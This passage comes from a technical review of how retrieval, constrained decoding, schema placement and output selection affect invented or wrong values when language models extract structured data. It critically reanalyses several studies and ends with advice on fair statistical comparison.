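Vivekanantha and colleagues recommend using the two models as a first pass before human checking. They report that at least one model was fully correct on 95.1% of fields, but their own counts give 339 of 384, or 88.3%. Neither model was fully correct on the other 45 fields. On most of these, both fell short to the same degree, and comparing their answers would reveal the problem only if the answers differed.

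Some of the shared errors may be mistakes in the answer key. Two medical students extracted the data for the key. A surgical resident checked their work and then graded the models against the key, knowing which answers came from a model. If the key was wrong and both models were right, both would be marked wrong. Gartlehner and colleagues' adjudicators avoided this problem by going back to the paper and correcting the key when necessary.

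Elicit and ChatGPT shared far fewer mistakes in Helms Andersen and colleagues' study. At least one made an error on 20 of the 90 items, but they made the same error only once, when both left out the same results. ChatGPT's errors were mostly in running text and Elicit's mostly in tables, which may explain the small overlap. How much a second model helps therefore depends on which models are paired and which papers they are used on.

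A team can estimate the rate of shared errors on its own documents by having people check a random sample of the entries on which the models agree. If 300 such entries contain no errors, the rate is probably below about 1%. The checkers can catch omissions only if the sample includes fields that both models left blank.

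## Comparing ways of generating the output

Checking entries by hand is slow, so developers want the model to make fewer errors. They can give the model more information, restrict what it can write, or generate several versions and choose one. Experiments that keep the task the same and change the method can show which of these helps, but many measure the format of the output more than whether the source text supports its values.

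### Retrieval and steps that don't exist

*Reducing hallucination in structured outputs via Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Béchard and Marquez Ayala, 2024) describes an early attempt at ServiceNow, a business software company, to use a language model to turn users' requests for automated processes into JSON workflows. A user might ask for a process that logs each new issue and copies it to another database table, and the model writes a workflow with a trigger and a list of steps. The model sometimes invents a step, because there are tens of thousands of possible steps and customers can add their own.

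ServiceNow's remedy was retrieval, in which a small second model searches the catalogue for steps and tables that fit the request and adds them to the prompt. The results below are for StarCoderBase-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on 157 requests typed by expert users.

| Measure | Without retrieval | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Steps that don't exist | 13.7% | 1.9% |
| Database tables that don't exist | 20.6% | 4.2% |
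| Overlap with the correct steps | 0.669 | 0.672 |
| Triggers exactly right | 54.7% | 66.4% |

An invented step can't match the answer key. If the model had replaced the invented steps with correct ones, the overlap would have risen by roughly 0.12, but it rose by 0.003. Either most of the replacements were real steps that didn't belong in the workflow, or the model lost about as many correct steps elsewhere as it gained. In one example, the retriever failed to suggest the step for sending a Slack message, so the model used a general notification step, which isn't what the user wanted but doesn't count as a hallucination because the step exists.

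On workflows from five other deployments of the platform, taking the suggestions away from the retrieval-trained model barely raised the rate of invented steps (from 1.8% to 2.0%) but lowered the overlap with the correct steps from 0.714 to 0.629. Without suggestions, the model used only steps it had seen in training, which were real but often wrong for the new customer.

Béchard and Marquez Ayala point out that a grammar could restrict the model to existing steps, but it wouldn't identify which of those steps the request needs. Constrained decoding has the same limitation in text-to-table work.

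### Constrained decoding on three kinds of text

Oestreich and Müller compared constrained decoding with ordinary prompting on 12 open models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. For ordinary prompting, the prompt contained one worked example and the model wrote a Markdown table. For constrained decoding, the model filled in a JSON schema. The table gives cell-level F1 for Qwen2.5-14B and the number of models that scored higher with constrained decoding.

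| Texts | Free | Constrained | Models that improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basketball reports, team tables | 0.764 | 0.964 | 11 of 12 |
| Basketball reports, player tables | 0.837 | 0.964 | 9 of 12 |
| Restaurant descriptions | 0.891 | 0.850 | 2 of 12 |
| Football commentaries | 0.647 | 0.581 | 4 of 12 |

Oestreich and Müller conclude that a schema helps when the model can copy numbers scattered through a text, and hurts when short sentences are packed with details. They suggest that it also hurts on long football commentaries because the model has to count events across the text, and strict formats may interfere with reasoning.

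However, adding the constraint also changed the format from Markdown to JSON. Leaving out an empty cell in Markdown can shift the rest of the row, as happened to Rajon Rondo's statistics, whereas JSON puts each value next to its field name. The team tables that Qwen2.5-14B generated without the constraint had a root-mean-square error of 33.7, perhaps because points sometimes landed in the wins column. With the schema, the error fell to 6.3. Asking for JSON without enforcing it might have produced some or all of this improvement.

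The row and column headers in the schemas also came from the answer key, and the free prompts included the same headers. Neither method had to identify which players and statistics belonged in the table, though both would have to with a new document. The experiment therefore can't show whether constrained decoding prevents invented rows or columns.

The scores leave out missing tables, and counting them can change which method scores higher. On player tables, Falcon3-1B scored 0.649 without the constraint and 0.536 with it, but it produced only 35.6% of the expected tables without the constraint and 84.1% with it. If each missing table scored zero, the scores would be about 0.23 without the constraint and 0.45 with it.

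Their F1 also treats wrong values leniently. It is

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

where *TP* counts the cells that match the key. *FN* counts cells where the key has a value and the output has either nothing or a different value. *FP* counts cells where the output has a value and the key has none. The basketball team table, with seven filled cells and one blank, shows the effect.

| Output | TP | FP | FN | F1 |
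|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every cell matches the key | 7 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Hawks' 95 points left blank | 6 | 0 | 1 | 0.92 |
| Hawks' 95 points written as 59 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 0.92 |
| A number in the Hawks' blank cell | 7 | 1 | 0 | 0.93 |

A wrong score lowers F1 no more than a blank does. Many studies would count the 59 as both a false positive and a false negative, which would give an F1 of 0.86. Every cell in the football tables should contain a count, so a model can't make the mistake of filling a cell that should be blank. If a share *a* of the cells is right, F1 is then 2*a*/(1 + *a*). Assuming the published figures pool all cells, Qwen's F1 results of 0.647 and 0.581 mean that about 48% and 41% of its football values were right.

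### Separating the constraint from the format

Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, makes the comparison missing from Oestreich and Müller's experiment, though on a different task. Qwen2.5-1.5B turned 200 meeting requests into calendar entries, once with JSON requested in the prompt and once with the same JSON schema enforced. All the output was valid in both cases, but the share of entirely correct entries fell from 91.5% to 48.0% with the schema enforced. The 95% interval for the drop is 36 to 51 percentage points.

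In one case, the user asked for a 30-minute meeting and the model booked 180 minutes. Of the 104 faulty entries with the enforced schema, 102 had only the duration wrong. The constraint clearly changed the values, but errors so concentrated in one numeric field may come from a problem specific to how this model and decoder write numbers. This result doesn't show that other fields or larger models would be affected as much.

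In Ray's broader test of three small models, enforcing a schema lowered the share of correct answers from 19.7% to 11.0%. But many of the correct answers without enforcement were in JSON that software couldn't use. If those count as failures, the drop is only from 12.0% to 11.0%. The larger drop therefore matters mainly to developers who can repair malformed JSON.

Singh and colleagues ran a similar test on the 115 meeting transcripts in the Structured Output Benchmark. The prompt always included the schema, and in the second condition the provider also enforced it. The last column below divides value accuracy by schema compliance, because records that break the schema score zero.

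| Model | Value accuracy | Schema compliance | Accuracy divided by compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23.7% → 27.0% | 86.0% → 95.6% | 27.6% → 28.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 19.0% → 21.2% | 77.3% → 86.9% | 24.6% → 24.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 18.0% → 17.3% | 86.9% → 80.8% | 20.7% → 21.4% |

Value accuracy seems to change mostly because more or fewer records follow the schema. Among records that do follow it, accuracy barely changes for any of the three models.

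This calculation is approximate. On meetings, the benchmark also reduces a record's score when its list of entries differs too much from the key's list. If the F1 between the two lists is below 0.90, the program multiplies the score by (F1/0.90)², so an F1 of 0.72 lowers the record's score by 36%. The records that follow the schema may also differ between conditions. The sample is also small. The largest gain, 3.3 points, equals the score of about four perfect records, and GPT-5.4's loss equals less than one.

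Oddly, enforcement still left up to a fifth of the records invalid. This may be because each response was limited to 2,048 tokens, and JSON that is cut off partway is invalid even if every token in it was allowed.

### Schema instructions in the prompt

Where a developer puts the schema can also affect the values. *LLMStructBench* (Tenckhoff, Koddenbrock and Rodner, 2026) tested 22 open models on 995 messages, such as sick-leave requests and conference registrations. GPT-4o had written the messages from JSON records, which served as the answer key after a manual check. The table compares three of the five prompting strategies, with totals across models.

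| Where the schema appears | Entirely correct records | Wrong or extra values | Missing fields or values | Unusable outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the prompt, with an example | 7,791 | 14,171 | 2,879 | 1,597 |
| Enforced by the software | 6,129 | 28,903 | 1,242 | 135 |
| Both | 7,646 | 20,652 | 1,169 | 18 |

Enforcement nearly eliminated unusable outputs and more than halved omissions, but the number of wrong values rose. Part of the rise comes from how errors are counted, since values can be marked wrong only if the output is readable. GPT-4o, which Tenckhoff and colleagues tested for reference, had almost no unusable outputs without enforcement, yet adding enforcement to its prompt raised the number of messages with an error from 473 to 555. Based on the reported percentages, messages with a missing value fell from about 44 to 28, while those with a wrong value rose from about 456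 to 544.

Enforcing the schema during decoding produced 29% fewer wrong values when the prompt also included the schema and an example. This suggests that models get too little guidance about what the fields mean when the schema is supplied only to the decoder. But differences in wording also count as wrong values, so the models may also have learned the answer key's style from the example.

Which method wins depends on how the results are combined. Tenckhoff and colleagues award 10 points for a perfect record and deduct 1 for a wrong value, 2 for a missing one and 15 for an unusable output. The prompt alone was best for 11 of the 22 models, and the combination for 8. But when the points are added up across all models, the combination wins by about 53,000 to 34,000, largely because a few Phi models produced so many unusable outputs without enforcement. Deducting more for a missing value than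 for a wrong one suits a test where every message contains all the answers, but it would reward guessing on real documents.

### Fields with no answer in the text

*PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) tests how the output format affects a model's answers when the evidence is missing. In one task, the model reads a social-media post with thousands of likes and hundreds of replies, but sees none of the replies, and has to describe the public reaction. The question stays the same across three output formats: prose, JSON with an "insufficient evidence" option, and JSON with required fields and no such option. The table shows how often five of the 13 models made up a reaction.

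| Model | Prose | JSON with the option | JSON without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88% | 60% | 100% |

The schema accounted for nearly all of the difference in GPT-5.5's results. The 100% figure is partly due to the design, since a model can't follow the last schema without inventing something. Haiku scored 0% because it refused to produce the JSON in all 40 trials. It therefore invented nothing, but a program that needed a record would have received an error. A study that excluded invalid outputs would have had no results for Haiku.

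The option to report insufficient evidence worked for GPT-5.5 and mostly for Opus, but all nine open models invented reactions in at least 60% of trials. Five of them also ran with constrained decoding that allowed the option, and none used it for the sentiment, the main themes or the sample reaction in 40 trials each. A developer who allows null in a schema still has to test whether the model uses it.

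Usman repeated the test with support tickets. When the customer's call had no transcript, GPT-5.5 invented a value for the required field for the customer's mood in all 20 trials. When there was a transcript, GPT-5.5 and the three Claude models filled in every field correctly.

A program scored the JSON while a language model judged the prose, which weakens the comparison. A second judge agreed with the first on 93% of the prose answers, so the difference in scoring can't explain GPT-5.5's jump from 2% to 100%, but it could matter for models whose rates changed by only a few points.

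### Copying a table that is already correct

Some systems look up the right data and then have a model write it out for the user. In *Structured Hallucination in Tool-Using Agents*, a paper from a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, Hoang measured how this step affects the values. A travel assistant received flight lists from real searches and only had to present them. Hoang tested 50 queries with four ways of delivering each result, for 200 trials in total.

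In three of the conditions, the model wrote the list as Markdown, as a block of JSON or under an enforced schema. All three preserved 87–89% of the field values on average, with errors such as wrong times, shortened names and missing rows. The fourth condition preserved 100% because it sent the data straight to the user's screen without passing it through the model.

The methods had similar averages but differed on the longest lists. Some outputs lost rows without warning and others broke off at a streaming limit. The enforced schema completed the list but took 1.5 times as long. A test with mostly short tables would not show these differences.

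The follow-up, *Fidelity Collapses with Table Size, Not Turn Count* (Hoang, 2026), varied the number of rows directly. Gemini 2.5 Flash received the first 5, 10 or more flights from the same search and had to show only the afternoon departures. Across six routes, 83% of its answers were fully correct with 5 rows and 6% with 100 rows. When the model only translated the request into settings for a program, which then filtered the rows and sent them to the screen, all 93 answers were correct.

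Most of the failures would pass a source check. Hoang examined 99 failed answers in a related test and found that in 96 of them nearly every value was real, but the table had the wrong set of rows. In one, the model showed 55 of 74 flights, so the table had a hallucination rate of zero and coverage of 74%. When the user then asked for afternoon flights, the model listed 45, but there were only 11.

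Over 24 longer conversations, the program's answers were fully correct 92.3% of the time and the model's 45.7%. Much of this 46.6-point gap comes from a strict rule that scores an answer zero if it has the wrong number of rows. With partial credit for matching fields, the scores are 98.2% and 82.7%, a gap of 15.5 points. The strict rule makes sense for someone who might miss the best flight, but it doesn't measure the share of wrong values.

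The answer key could also favor the program, because the same filtering software produced both. If that software misinterpreted "afternoon", the program would still match the key, while a model that interpreted the word correctly would lose credit. Hoang, who works for the company that runs the assistant, acknowledges this risk and checked the 99 failures by hand.

The key did contain mistakes. On one group of questions, the model initially beat the program by 59% to 52%. Hoang investigated this surprising result and found three faults in the test. After Hoang corrected them, the program led by 100% to 48%. The corrections may all be right, but researchers who look for faults only when their preferred method loses will tend to miss the faults that help it. They also need to check a random sample of the results they expected.

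### Choosing among several outputs

A developer can also leave the prompt and format alone and run the model several times. Yoshida, Deguchi and colleagues (2026), in *TableMBR*, generate 32 tables from the same text with Map&Make and keep the one that agrees best with the others. For *n* candidate tables, the method chooses

$$h^* = \arg\max_h \frac{1}{n}\sum_{r} u(h,r)$$

where *u* measures the agreement between tables *h* and *r*. It averages three F1 scores, for the row headers, the column headers and the cells. Each cell counts together with its headers, so the same number in a different column doesn't count as full agreement.

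The football commentaries give the clearest evidence about values, because the columns are fixed and the text determines every count.

| Tables generated | Gemini 2.5 Flash, cells right | GPT-4.1 mini, cells right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.7% | 53.4% |
| 4 | 84.2% | 53.4% |
| 16 | 86.8% | 54.5% |
| 32 | 87.0% | 54.3% |

With Gemini, the share of wrong values fell from about 20% to 13% when 32 tables were generated, and generating only four gave more than half of that improvement. The 23% relative improvement in accuracy given in the abstract applies only to the hardest columns, where the share of correct cells rose from 60.5% to 74.5%. Across all columns, the relative improvement was 9%.

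GPT-4.1 mini hardly benefited. As with repeated calls to one verifier, agreement can't correct a mistake that most attempts share. On basketball team tables, where exact matches were already extremely rare, choosing by agreement made several scores worse. Yoshida and colleagues call this convergence to a false consensus.

The comparison may slightly overstate the method's benefit. The baseline was a single table sampled with the same fairly random settings (a temperature of 1.0) as the 32 candidates. Developers who need only one table often choose less random settings, which might give a stronger baseline.

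### A fair test of two methods

To test whether constrained decoding leads to more unsupported values, a developer should compare it with unconstrained decoding, giving both methods the same documents, instructions and worked example and having both write JSON with the same fields. The developer should choose the fields before seeing an answer key, allow null, and include documents that lack some of the values. The methods then differ only in whether the software enforces the schema.

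Here is an invented result for 100 documents with 10 fields each. The text gives a value for 800 of the 1,000 fields.

| Outcome | Free | Constrained |
|---|---|---|
| Supported value | 660 | 740 |
| Contradicted value | 20 | 50 |
| Invented value | 10 | 40 |
| Correct blank | 170 | 160 |
| Missed value | 40 | 10 |
| Lost because the output was unusable | 100 | 0 |

The hallucination rate among filled entries is 4.3% for free generation (30 of 690) and 10.8% for constrained decoding (90 of 830). Coverage is 82.5% for free generation and 92.5% for constrained decoding. The constraint yields 80 more supported values and 60 more unsupported ones, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how harmful an error is. If the developer dropped the unusable outputs, free generation would appear to have a coverage of 91.7%, and the constraint would seem to add errors with almost no gain in coverage.

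Because both methods process the same documents, the developer can compare them document by document. Let *b* be the number of documents that only the first method gets entirely right, and *c* the number that only the second gets right. For *n* documents, the difference in accuracy is (*b* − *c*)/*n*, and its standard error is about

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

Suppose one method gets 134 of 200 documents right and the other gets 120, with 24 documents that only the first gets right (*b*) and 10 that only the second gets right (*c*). The difference is 7 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 1 to 13. Treating the results as coming from two separate sets of documents would give an interval of about −2 to 16, which would not rule out there being no difference.

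Counting individual fields instead of documents gives a larger sample, but a document with one error often has others. In Hoang's conversations, the model failed 72% of the time after a failed answer and 31% after a correct one. Hoang therefore repeatedly drew whole conversations at random to calculate the interval for the 46.6-point gap, and got 36 to 57 points. A developer can do the same for tables by drawing whole documents and recalculating the difference each time.

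The check also has to treat both methods alike. A string search would favor a method that copies from the source text, as it did with Kolluru and colleagues' hybrid, and a language-model judge might score one layout higher. To reduce the layout problem, the developer can convert all the output to a plain list of entries, each with its row and column or field name, and mix the two methods' entries before comparing them with the source text.
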